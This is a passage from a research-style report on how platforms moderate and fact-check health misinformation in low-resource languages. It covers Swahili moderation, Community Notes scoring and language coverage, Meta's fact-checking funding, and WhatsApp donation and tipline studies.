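Over 80 million people in several countries speak Swahili, and the same word can mean different things in each country. "Shoga", for example, can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. Elswah used 23 interviews with moderators, creators and digital rights advocates to identify three ways platforms deal with this variety.

| Approach | Platform | Rules | Who reviews Swahili posts |
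|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Meta | The same for all users | Kenyans, who also review English posts from around the world |
| Local | TikTok | Some differ by country | Mostly Kenyans, who review only East African posts |
| Multi-country | JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum | Adapted to each country | People from the country where the post originated |

Meta's approach is the simplest to apply, and company representatives argued that uniform rules also make it easier to resist governments that want to silence critics. But it means moderators spend part of their time on posts from places they do not know. One Kenyan moderator described reviewing posts from Norway and the United States as well as East Africa.

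TikTok adapts some rules to local customs. Kenyans could post about khat, a stimulant leaf that is a cash crop in Kenya, but moderators had to flag the same content from Tanzania. But the outsourcing firm in Nairobi hired mostly Kenyans, who sometimes had to guess what Tanzanians meant or ask a supervisor who was also Kenyan. Local rules can also stop people from challenging local norms.

JamiiForums recruits reviewers from each country. It uses automation only to remove spam and insults and to hide posts that many people have reported. A moderator then decides whether to restore the hidden posts. Digital rights advocates praised the results, but no one has compared its error rate with TikTok's or Meta's. JamiiForums has only about three million users, and its method would cost far more on a larger platform.

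For health misinformation, who reviews posts probably matters more than which rules they apply. The claim that vaccines cause infertility is false everywhere, so a single rule could cover all countries, but reviewers need to understand the slang, jokes and local disease names people use to express it.

### How weak moderation develops

Suppose someone in Nairobi posts a vaccine rumour in Sheng, a fast-changing mixture of Swahili, English and other languages that many young Kenyans speak. Several separate weaknesses make the platform less likely to handle the post correctly.

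The software has few examples of Sheng to learn from. Developers often use a multilingual model instead, which learns mostly from English and applies what it learns to other languages. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, by Nicholas and Bhatia, examines this approach, which Meta and Google say can detect harmful content in dozens of languages. The text available in low-resource languages often comes from Wikipedia, religious works or poor machine translations, which do not resemble rumours in Sheng.

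Researchers could collect better examples from social media, but companies restrict access to their data. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 people who work on language technology or harmful content in the same four languages, including staff at Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. Academics among them complained that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts, and that TikTok offered research access only in the United States and Europe. A Swahili researcher noticed that coded phrases for inciting ethnic violence in Kenya changed between the 2007 and 2022 elections, but could not get the data to study how. Slang for vaccines and diseases may change in a similar way.

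Someone then has to label the examples as harmful or harmless. One company had Kenyans label examples in Swahili dialects that they did not understand. People from different regions can reasonably disagree about what a phrase means, but the usual training methods reduce their answers to a single label. The company may then train its software on the resulting mistakes, and the moderators' later decisions can become training data too.

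Another weakness is how software splits words into fragments, which may also contribute to models' poor results in Wolof and Yoruba. The usual methods group letters that often occur together, which works well in English but badly in languages that build long words from many parts. If the software splits the Quechua word "rimanqakuma" ("they will definitely speak") in the wrong places, the model may lose the parts that mark the future tense and the emphasis. A linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly when the team split words according to Quechua grammar, so more data alone might not solve the problem.

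Software often mistakes posts for English when they mix English with another language or when they are in another language written in the Latin alphabet. It can also confuse a mix of Tamil and English with a mix of Telugu and English. These errors may send a post to a moderator who cannot read it.

Even a correctly labelled post may go to a moderator who doesn't know its language. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, relays a Christian Science Monitor interview with Bereket Tsegay, who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. He spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, but he took it down if many people had reported it.

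Under that rule, a video of someone calmly saying that a vaccine causes infertility would stay online, because the falsehood is entirely in the words. A nurse correcting the rumour could lose her video if enough people reported it.

Tsegay is also a union organiser, according to his biography on platform.coop, so he has an interest in exposing bad working conditions. Chamisa sells moderation software for African languages. But moderators in the four-language study independently described similar problems. They got about two weeks of training and then had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Reviewing 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift would leave less than 30 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to look up an unfamiliar medical claim.

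Companies could fix many of these problems by spending more, but they have little commercial reason to do so. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, an article on Africa, argues that platforms neglect markets they consider marginal to their profits. A former Meta employee told Shahid and colleagues that the company's safety team put the United States first because most of Meta's revenue came from Western markets. Small firms in the same study said large companies wanted their tools and datasets only for free.

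The cost is high but not prohibitive. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in all eight languages they studied would cost 7.9% of Twitter's global revenue, using cautious assumptions about the work required. None of the languages was African, and the researchers did not estimate the cost for health claims.

Better models may remove some of the technical obstacles. The engineers Shahid and colleagues interviewed mostly described older systems, and the leading commercial models of 2026 answer medical questions in Swahili almost as well as in English. But a model that handles standard Swahili may still do poorly with Sheng, and a platform would have to pay to run it on an enormous number of posts.

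### Removal of accurate content

The same weaknesses can lead platforms to remove harmless posts. In February 2025, TikTok deleted the account of Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts in Swahili, mostly about politics. TikTok restored it after he appealed, but he never learned why it had been deleted. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* describes a March 2026 media report alleging that people in Ethiopia had used TikTok's moderation to silence legitimate voices, and gives TikTok's response. The report's title refers to mass reporting, in which many users complain about the same account at once.

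Translation is another source of error. Some companies translated posts from Quechua into Spanish before reviewing them, and some moderators received Tamil posts in English without knowing the original language. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, people read posts in Mandarin or in English translation and judged whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native speakers reading the originals.

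None of these cases involves health, but moderation software could also flag accurate health information. The Twitter audit found that software often flagged tweets that quoted hate speech in order to discuss it. A filter might likewise flag a health ministry's post that repeats a rumour before correcting it, especially if the software processes keywords more accurately than the rest of the sentence. If a platform responds to vaccine rumours in Hausa by making a poor filter stricter, it could remove many of the corrections as well.

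### What the companies report

Company representatives told Elswah and colleagues that automated tools for low-resource languages were difficult and expensive to build because training data was so scarce. One American policy manager said their company adapted its enforcement to a particular language only during a crisis or under government pressure. TikTok told the Christian Science Monitor that it combines technology with human moderators in many languages and keeps expanding its coverage, but it declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover.

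Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 accepts that some languages and dialects may be harder to moderate than others. In response, it points to speech recognition software that Meta has released for over 1,600 languages, including 500 low-resource ones. The software could help platforms moderate videos and voice recordings, because they rely heavily on transcripts and captions to do so. However, Meta presents it as a benefit to education and free expression, not as part of its moderation.

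Meta now concentrates its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it acts only after a user reports a post. It also requires higher confidence before its systems remove content, which should reduce wrongful removals but let more harmful posts through. Meta may search more actively for some types of harmful content in countries in crisis, as it did for hateful conduct in Libya.

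The report's section on the right to health lists protections for teenagers using Meta's AI products and a system for American schools to report bullying and other safety problems, but no action against health misinformation. For misinformation in general, Meta relies on independent fact-checkers outside the United States and on Community Notes within it.

The rules on fraud could still cover fake doctors who sell supplements, and Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025. But a vaccine rumour that promotes no product fits none of the priorities Meta names. If Meta treats the rumour as a less severe violation, it will act only after someone reports the post. This policy particularly disadvantages speakers of neglected languages, because a report achieves little if no reviewer can read the post.

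Platforms have also been cutting moderation staff. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) covers dismissed workers who are challenging the company's plans. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, some of them in its safety teams. It also cites reports from June that Meta planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI. The moderator numbers from 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how many people now review posts in each language. If the replacement software works well mainly in English, these cuts will do the most damage in languages that already had few human reviewers.

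## Fact-checking programmes, Community Notes and the languages they cover

A platform can leave a false post online and attach a correction instead of removing it. Facebook and Instagram use professional fact-checkers for this in many countries and volunteers in the United States. X uses volunteers and, increasingly, AI models. All of these systems need people who can read the language of the post, and in many languages hardly anyone takes part.

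### From a flagged post to a label

Meta's fact-checking programme began in December 2016. It pays independent organisations, which must be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or belong to its European counterpart. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, explain that Meta's software may flag a post as likely misinformation, users may report it, or a fact-checker may find it independently. The fact-checker then researches the claim and can rate the post false, altered or partly false.

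Meta then decides what to do with the post. It labels the post, adds the fact-check, notifies the person who posted it and shows the post to fewer people. It may also stop recommending the post and refuse to run it as an advertisement, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The post stays online unless it breaks another rule.

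One fact-check can cover many posts, because Meta's software looks for copies of a debunked claim and labels them too. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that Meta put fact-checking labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025. This matching suits AI-generated content that hundreds of pages post automatically, but it presumably works less well if a model rewords the claim each time.

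The programme has large gaps even where it is well staffed. The Oversight Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never review the vast majority of posts in their queues. Expressions of opinion and politicians' statements are exempt from fact-checking. Fact-checkers also cannot rate a video as fake if it carries one of Meta's AI labels, though they could presumably still rate the claims of an AI-generated doctor in the video as false.

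### Evidence that fact-checks reduce the spread of false claims

Indicator describes a working paper, led by researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, that measured the programme's effects. From December 2021, one of the researchers worked for 18 months as a fact-checker at AFP Factuel, the French news agency's fact-checking unit. He recorded the origin, topic and spread of 944 false stories. The team then compared the stories AFP had fact-checked with similar ones it had not, for example because nobody had time or the evidence was not definitive.

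The fact-checks reduced the reach of false stories on Facebook, but the size of the effect is less certain because AFP did not choose the stories at random. If the fact-checkers tended to pick stories when they were most popular, some would have faded anyway.

Part of the reduction may have come from users rather than from Meta's algorithm, for instance because people were less willing to share a post labelled "false". If so, a correction could still help on a platform that does not reduce the post's distribution. But all of this evidence comes from French, a language with an established fact-checking unit, and a label can only have this effect if somebody checks the claim first.

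### Who pays for fact-checking

Meta's fact-checking programme has paid for a large part of the world's fact-checking. Meta had contributed more than $100 million by 2022, according to the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*, which reports that the programme reaches over 115 countries. SciDev.Net's *Big tech ‘failing’ to curb fake news in global South* (2023) cites an IFCN survey in which the programme supplied 45.2% of fact-checking organisations' income. SciDev.Net also found that Meta paid at least $300 to $500 for each fact-check.

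Fact-checking organisations differ in how much they depend on Meta's funding. Stewart and colleagues cite IFCN survey figures for 2024, when 7.8% of organisations relied almost entirely on Meta and 26.7% received nothing from it. If the funding ended, 30% expected to produce fewer fact-checks and 8% thought they might close.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, and closed it that spring, when volunteers' notes began to appear. Indicator confirmed that Meta renewed many contracts elsewhere to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that volunteers can sign up, but that the public will not see notes during the test and fact-checking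 will continue.

Meta hopes notes will eventually replace fact-checkers in these countries but has given no date. It does not appear to have announced what will happen to the remaining fact-checking contracts in 2027. A spokesperson told Engadget that there were no changes "at this time" (*Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). In Europe, Meta's press office confirmed to XYZ that its partnerships continued but did not say how long they would last (*Meta's fact-checking U-turn*).

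The uncertainty is hardest on countries with few fact-checkers. Francisco (2026) reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* that Meta was the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center. When Meta scaled back its contract, the centre turned to government bodies and private companies. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, describes a successful project with the police on scams. Such partnerships may keep a newsroom open, but they could also steer it towards the subjects its partners care about. A police force, for example, has more reason to support work on scams than on vaccine rumours.

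### How the Community Notes algorithm works

Anyone who meets the entry requirements can join Community Notes and rate other people's notes as helpful or not. On X, new members can write notes only after their ratings have helped decide the status of five notes. A note is published only if raters from opposing sides agree that it is helpful, because a simple majority vote would let one political side outvote the other. X has published the algorithm it uses to find this agreement, and Meta built its own system from it.

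The algorithm tries to predict the rating that each person would give each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is the average of all ratings. The rater intercept is high for people who find most notes helpful. The rater factor places each person on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note after adjusting for raters' generosity and viewpoints, and the note appears under the post if this intercept passes a threshold.

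The algorithm uses only the ratings. It finds the intercepts and factors that best reproduce them, penalising large intercepts more heavily than large factors. If people's viewpoints could explain a set of ratings, the algorithm therefore accounts for those ratings mainly through the factors, and the note intercept stays low.

The table uses invented numbers to show roughly how three notes would score. A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one as 0, and the overall mean is 0.5. Half the raters have a factor of +1 and the other half −1, and all are equally generous.

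| Note | Ratings from the +1 group | Ratings from the −1 group | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All helpful | All helpful | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | All helpful | All unhelpful | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | All helpful | None | About 0.4 | About 0.1 |

Only note A has a high intercept. Note C may be just as accurate, and everyone who rated it found it helpful, but its ratings don't show whether the other group would agree.

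Notes in a language with few raters often resemble note C. If a note on a Hausa vaccine rumour gets only a few ratings, the penalty keeps its intercept close to zero. If those raters share the same views, more ratings from like-minded people will not help much. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found that good notes in small groups can wait indefinitely for a rating from someone with a different viewpoint.

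The algorithm bases its scale of viewpoints on whichever division best explains past ratings, and that division need not be political. The Oversight Board gives the example of a country where raters split over a football star. An accurate note about a vaccine might please only one side and never appear if the main split were over vaccines, but it could pass easily if the split were over something else.

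To help smaller groups, X uses separate scoring models for newer regions and non-English speakers, which make it easier for a note to appear. Stewart and colleagues reason that if these adjustments worked, notes would have similar chances of publication in every language.

### Notes written and published in each language

X published 2.30% of Community Notes written in South Asian languages, compared with 8.25% of notes worldwide, according to the Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025). The South Asian notes typically needed over 80 ratings before they appeared.

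The alliance, which wants Meta to keep professional fact-checkers in India, also counted every note in ten Indian languages from the programme's start to early December 2025.

| Language | Contributors | Notes written | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 389 | 1,264 | 40 |
| Urdu | 204 | 544 | 9 |
| Tamil | 100 | 224 | 4 |
| Malayalam | 26 | 83 | 0 |
| Marathi | 45 | 70 | 0 |
| Telugu | 18 | 21 | 1 |
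| Kannada | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Bengali | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Gujarati | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Punjabi | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Bengali is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, yet it had ten Community Notes in almost five years, and none was rated helpful. Volunteers also wrote notes on a Marathi post containing an AI-manipulated video, but none passed the helpfulness threshold.

The shortage of writers is a bigger problem than the algorithm. If X had published these notes at the worldwide rate, about 185 helpful notes would have appeared instead of 55, still a tiny number for ten languages. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate found that South Asian languages accounted for 0.094% of all notes, although the region has about 4.9% of X's monthly users. Many of those users post in English, which explains some of this fiftyfold gap but probably not all of it.

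Stewart and colleagues found 79 languages among 671,358 Community Notes from September 2024 to June 2025. The top five languages accounted for over 90% of the notes, and 34 languages had ten notes or fewer. Most volunteers write in only one language, so they rarely fill the gaps in others, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

Community Notes can do well in languages other than English. Japanese made up 10.5% of the notes in *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a research dataset, just ahead of Spanish at 9.9%. The number of notes on X fell by 26% in the first ten months of 2025, but Indicator (2025) found that the Japanese programme held up relatively well.

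More volunteers do not guarantee more published notes. *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reports an analysis of 1.76 million notes by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. The share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. The English share may have fallen because English speakers wrote more notes than raters could handle.

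AI models could write notes in languages with few volunteers. On X, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator figures that Mündges cites. But even accurate AI-written notes in Bengali would need ratings from enough Bengali speakers with different views. Meta does not plan to let AI models submit notes, although people can use AI to help write them.

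### Meta's case for notes, and the objections

When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's American fact-checking programme, he said, without giving evidence, that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Meta has better arguments for Community Notes. Volunteers can add context to opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers cannot rate, and a note does not reduce a post's distribution or penalise its author. Some research that the Oversight Board cites suggests that groups of ordinary people can approach the accuracy of professionals, and that readers may trust notes more than fact-checkers' warnings.

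Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) states that notes do not replace the company's other moderation. Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. That could cover a post telling people to drink something poisonous, but might not cover a rumour that vaccination causes infertility years later.

In September 2026, Meta reported that its American programme had 1.4 million contributors, up from about 70,000 a year earlier, and more than 50,000 notes. It also said the daily volume of notes was double that of the old fact-checks.

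The notes seem to cover different claims from those fact-checkers choose, though. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had one, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine and the health benefits of nicotine pouches. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time. The test uses only claims that one fact-checker chose, so it does not measure the quality of notes in general, but it shows that volunteers are not doing the same job as AFP.

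Mündges, who coordinates the European fact-checkers' network and so has an interest in the outcome, compares Meta's 50,000 American notes with the 49.34 million fact-checking labels in the EU. He attributes most of the difference to automatic matching, which can apply one fact-check to every copy of a post, whereas volunteers must write and rate a new note for each copy. The comparison is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim about daily volume, unless Meta left out the labels on copies or the American fact-checking programme was much smaller than the European one.

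Community Notes are also slow to appear. The Oversight Board cites one study that found notes on X appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post, and another that found an average delay of 26 hours. Either delay would give a health rumour time to spread widely before readers saw a correction.

National borders also create a gap in coverage. American Community Notes do not appear to users elsewhere, and Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labelling posts by foreign publishers. A false vaccine claim from an American page could therefore reach English speakers in Nigeria without a note or a fact-checker's label.

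The Oversight Board accepted that community notes could help where professional fact-checkers are scarce or absent. But it doubted that notes could be Meta's main defence against misinformation, because few are published, those arrive late, and they depend on reliable sources that volunteers can cite. Most of its evidence came from X, since Meta had shared little data. The Board advised Meta to delay introducing notes in countries whose languages the system could not handle. At the time, Meta's notes worked in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese, none of which is a low-resource language.

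Meta agreed to follow the advice in part. After Meta announced the Latin American test, the board urged it not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). The IFCN objected that some of the 16 countries, such as Nicaragua and Venezuela, had the conditions the board had warned about. The test adds no language to Meta's list because Spanish was already on it.

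Community Notes may become less effective if fact-checkers lose their funding. On X, 12% of notes that cite a professional fact-check are published, compared with 8.3% of all notes. Stewart and colleagues found that volunteers rarely cite fact-checkers, so most notes would be unaffected. The loss would be greater in a language where one organisation publishes all the fact-checks.

### Fact-checks in neglected languages

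Professional fact-checking also has shortages. When SciDev.Net investigated Meta's programme in 2023, India had 11 partner organisations working in 16 languages, for more than 496 million people on Meta's platforms. Nigeria had three partners covering four languages, including English, although Nigerians speak more than 500. These counts are three years old and do not show how many fact-checks each language received.

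Even the languages on the list may get only translated fact-checks. Dubawa's editor told SciDev.Net that his team usually wrote a fact-check in English, then translated it into Hausa or Yoruba. This works for rumours that circulate in several languages but is less useful for one that exists only in Hausa, because somebody has to notice the rumour before there is a fact-check to translate.

Local claims are also harder to check. A fact-checker at Factly, which works in Telugu and English, said that claims in dominant languages usually leave a digital trail, while checking a local claim may require a visit to the place. Meta pays a few hundred dollars per fact-check, and a trip to a distant clinic could easily cost more than that.

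SciDev.Net reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a woman in Nigeria heard an audio message in an Igbo Facebook group claiming that a broth of onion and ginger would prevent infection. To label such a message automatically, Meta would need an existing fact-check and software that could match that fact-check to spoken Igbo. Better matching software will not help if nobody has checked the claim. The same limit applies when software tries to match messages that people send to WhatsApp tiplines.

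More labels would not always help. Bharat Nayak, an Indian fact-checker, told SciDev.Net that Facebook often flagged accurate news in several Indian languages as misinformation, and had sometimes flagged fact-checks as well.

### How much fact-checking concerns health

Francisco describes an IFCN survey of 137 organisations in which public health was among the most common subjects of fact-checks, along with elections, politics and social issues. The ranking does not show what share of fact-checks concern health or how that share varies by language.

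The share rose during the pandemic, when nearly 100 organisations in an IFCN alliance produced more than 11,000 fact-checks about COVID-19 in 40 languages, with support from WhatsApp. But the Factly fact-checker described COVID-19 as an exception, because political news usually dominates. Capacity built for a pandemic may therefore do little to counter routine rumours about malaria treatment or childhood vaccines.

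Community Notes data cannot easily fill this gap. X publishes the text of each note but not the post it refers to, which is why Stewart and colleagues did not analyse topics. Researchers could search the notes for medical terms, but only ten notes are in Bengali.

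## Samples and tiplines from WhatsApp and other private messaging

Meta can attach a fact-check to a Facebook post because its software can read the post. It cannot find and label false claims in the same way on WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption hides messages from the company. Researchers instead collect messages by asking users to donate them, joining groups that are open to anyone, or running tiplines. They have found many false health claims, but in the most detailed count of AI-generated messages, which dates from 2023, the content was mostly political and religious.

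### What WhatsApp can observe

WhatsApp can read messages that recipients report and posts in its channels, which broadcast to any number of followers. Channels are public and are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company can moderate them much as it moderates Facebook.

The app also labels a message "Forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of at least five people. The label reflects the length of the chain, not the size of the audience. If the maker of a fake doctor video posted it directly in 100 large groups, members would see no label. Even WhatsApp cannot reconstruct a message's full route, according to *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025).

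When someone types "@Meta AI" in a WhatsApp chat to ask the built-in chatbot a question, that part of the conversation is not end-to-end encrypted, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. Meta can use it to train its models or for other purposes listed in its privacy policy. The rest of the chat stays encrypted.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system for optional features, such as message summaries, that keeps the messages hidden from Meta and WhatsApp. In May 2026 Meta used this system for Incognito Chat, a version of Meta AI whose conversations the company says it cannot read. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that the model runs in an isolated part of Meta's servers that the company's engineers and logging systems cannot access. Meta does not store the conversations, and Help Net Security's *WhatsApp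 adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* gives a question about a health concern as an example of what people might ask.

This may help someone who is afraid to ask about HIV anywhere else. But it also means that Meta has no record of any wrong answers the chatbot gives in Hausa. Researchers could still test the chatbot with their own questions, but they could not learn what people ask it.

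### AI-generated content in donated messages

Private groups carry the vast majority of WhatsApp messages, according to *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on analysing encrypted data. Researchers study these groups by asking members to donate messages. Donors choose which groups to share, and software removes phone numbers and email addresses. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard built a donation tool that several projects have used.

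In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella looked for AI-generated content in WhatsApp messages donated by about 400 people in rural India. Their groups, numbering more than 1,000, had shared over a million items. Garimella examined about 2,000 that WhatsApp had labelled "Forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or about 0.6% at most, were AI-generated. These included pictures of a railway station that did not exist and a video of a muscular monk attacking Muslims. None of the examples Garimella describes concerns health.

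The true figure may have been higher, because Garimella identified AI-generated items by hand and could have missed convincing ones. Garimella found no AI-generated text, perhaps because models still wrote poor Hindi or because people cannot reliably recognise such text. The donors were also not a representative sample.

Other evidence from India at the time suggests that AI-generated content was uncommon. During the 2024 general election, Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content the researchers had seen was AI-generated, according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Fact-checkers said most fakes relied on simple editing or false captions. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which runs a tipline for suspected AI-generated media, found that synthetic soundtracks on manipulated videos were more common than full deepfakes. A World Economic Forum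 article (2024) describes the unit's work.

These figures are a poor guide to WhatsApp in 2026, because AI-generated content has probably become more common there since, as it has on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained text written or edited by AI by August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Web pages are very different from forwarded messages, so the web estimate can't be applied to WhatsApp. Repeating Garimella's count, preferably in several languages and with health as a separate category, would show how much the share on WhatsApp has changed.

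### Health misinformation in donated messages

Other donation projects have measured misinformation without examining whether AI produced it. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) collected messages labelled "Forwarded many times" in three countries. Native speakers then sorted the messages by subject and checked any factual claims.

| Country | Donors | Viral messages | Misinformation | Misinformation that fact-checkers had already debunked |
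|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 31 men from one village | 604 | 158 (26%) | 60 |
| Indonesia | 74 university students | 177 | 53 (30%) | 17 |
| Colombia | 75 adults | 610 | 64 (10%) | 20 |

The subjects varied widely. False claims in the Indian village were mostly about politics and religion. In Indonesia, 16 of the 28 viral health messages were false, and these 16 made up 9% of all the viral messages collected there. One recommended raw papaya juice as a cure for dengue fever, and another claimed that onions cure snake bites. In Colombia, about 11 messages, or 2% of the total, contained health misinformation, often about vaccines.

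These samples show that the health share of false messages can range from almost nothing to nearly a third, so a figure for misinformation in general cannot be used as a figure for health misinformation. The samples are too small and unusual to show that health misinformation is more common in Indonesia than in Colombia, and some of the difference may come from comparing students with a broader group of adults.

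Liu and colleagues used a larger and more careful sample. The project chose ten districts in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh at random, then ten villages in each. Surveyors recruited donors to match each village's mix of ages, castes and religions. By June 2024, 3,500 people had donated more than five million messages from 5,953 groups. A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 viral items and classed 401, about 20%, as misinformation. The published figures do not separate health claims from other claims.

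Both projects studied viral messages partly to protect privacy, since a widely forwarded message is less likely to contain anything personal. But by Liu and colleagues' figures, only about 1.5% of messages had been forwarded enough to get the label. The sample would miss a vaccine rumour that someone retells in their own words. It would also miss a chat between a mother and daughter, because the tool accepts only groups with at least six members.

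Donation also raises a problem of consent, because the donor agrees to share a group's messages but the other members may not know. WhatsApp Explorer, a donation tool, replaces senders' names with pseudonyms but otherwise keeps the full messages on a central server, according to *Synopsis*. A message about somebody's illness could still identify them to someone who knows the family. People in groups that discuss HIV or abortion may therefore be the least willing to donate, which would leave some of the most sensitive health claims out of the data.

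### Vaccine messages in public groups

A WhatsApp group is effectively public if somebody posts its invitation link online. Researchers can search for these links, join the groups and collect messages automatically. This produces far more data than asking users to donate their messages, but only from groups that strangers can join.

In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, Dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) used this method to study vaccine misinformation in Brazil. They searched a large archive of messages from 2020 to 2023 for Portuguese words about vaccination, including deliberate misspellings such as "v4c1n4", which people sometimes use as a code. Removing near-duplicates left 80,257 messages from 932 groups. Four medical professionals then labelled a random sample of 950.

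At least three of the four reviewers judged 286 messages, or 30%, to be misinformation. They split evenly on another 84, which the team did not count as misinformation. Counting these as misinformation would have raised the share to 39%, so the result depends considerably on how researchers treat doubtful cases.

The 30% is a share of the messages about vaccines, not of all messages, and the archive grew out of a search for political groups. Family groups may discuss vaccines differently. The share also varied between groups, from very little in some to nearly everything in a few, so a health agency that joined only a handful could get a badly distorted picture. Most of the messages predate the wide use of AI writing tools, so the dataset is more useful as a baseline for human-made misinformation than as evidence about AI.

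The team also tested whether software could find the false messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given eight labelled examples, caught about 94% of the misinformation, but roughly 40% of the messages it flagged were not misinformation. A much simpler statistical method caught 71%, and about 30% of the messages it flagged were not misinformation. GPT-5.1 would therefore be more useful for choosing messages for a doctor to check than for labelling them automatically.

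Most of the 20 models wrongly flagged an angry message blaming COVID-19 deaths on a refusal to buy vaccines, apparently because of its tone. Most also missed a sly remark about whether "some vaccine" had gone wrong. The models made these mistakes in Portuguese, which has far more digital text than Hausa or Zulu.

Health is also a regular subject in Pakistani WhatsApp groups. *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021) analysed 20,000 text messages and 6,000 images, videos and voice notes. Of the media items that appeared in three or more groups, 11% were about health, compared with 29.7% about religion and 19.8% about politics. The 11% includes accurate health information as well as false claims.

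### What tiplines collect

Many fact-checking organisations run their own tiplines on WhatsApp. LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan and Taiwan, has a single official account instead, according to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022).

*Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compared tips from India's 2019 general election with messages in public WhatsApp groups over the same period to test how well a tipline reflects what is circulating. The tipline received 67% of the images and 23% of the texts that were shared more than 100 times in those groups. Indian fact-checks from the same period matched only 12 of 119 popular sets of similar texts.

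About 80% of the most popular images reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, presumably because they were already spreading in private ones. This is the best evidence that tiplines can give early warning. But the organisers had advertised this tipline in the press and on Facebook during a national election, so a small one for routine health rumours might receive far fewer tips.

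*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025), a later study, includes more health claims and a low-resource language. It analysed 580 text tips that six Indian organisations received during a severe wave of COVID-19. About 37% of the tips concerned the disease, including a question about whether inhaling steam helps. Fact-checkers took an average of 2.15 days to publish an answer in English, 2.98 in Hindi and 3.2 in Telugu. The Telugu average comes from only 110 tips, and the averages exclude claims that were never answered, so the real disadvantage for Telugu could be larger or smaller.

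Shahi and Hale's analysis included only languages with more than 100 checked text tips. This excluded Bengali and Tamil, even though West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, where these are the main languages, were both holding elections. Speakers of these languages may have sent few tips, or the six organisations may have lacked an audience among them or the staff to handle their tips. No user in the data had sent checked claims to more than one organisation, which suggests that each has its own audience. If none has an audience among Bengali speakers, a lack of Bengali tips is weak evidence that Bengali rumours aren't spreading.

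Fact-checkers also could not give a verdict on about two thirds of the 580 tips, because they were inconclusive, too vague or out of scope, such as a question about the capital of India. Only about 24% of the tips were false or partly false.

### Why tips cannot measure prevalence

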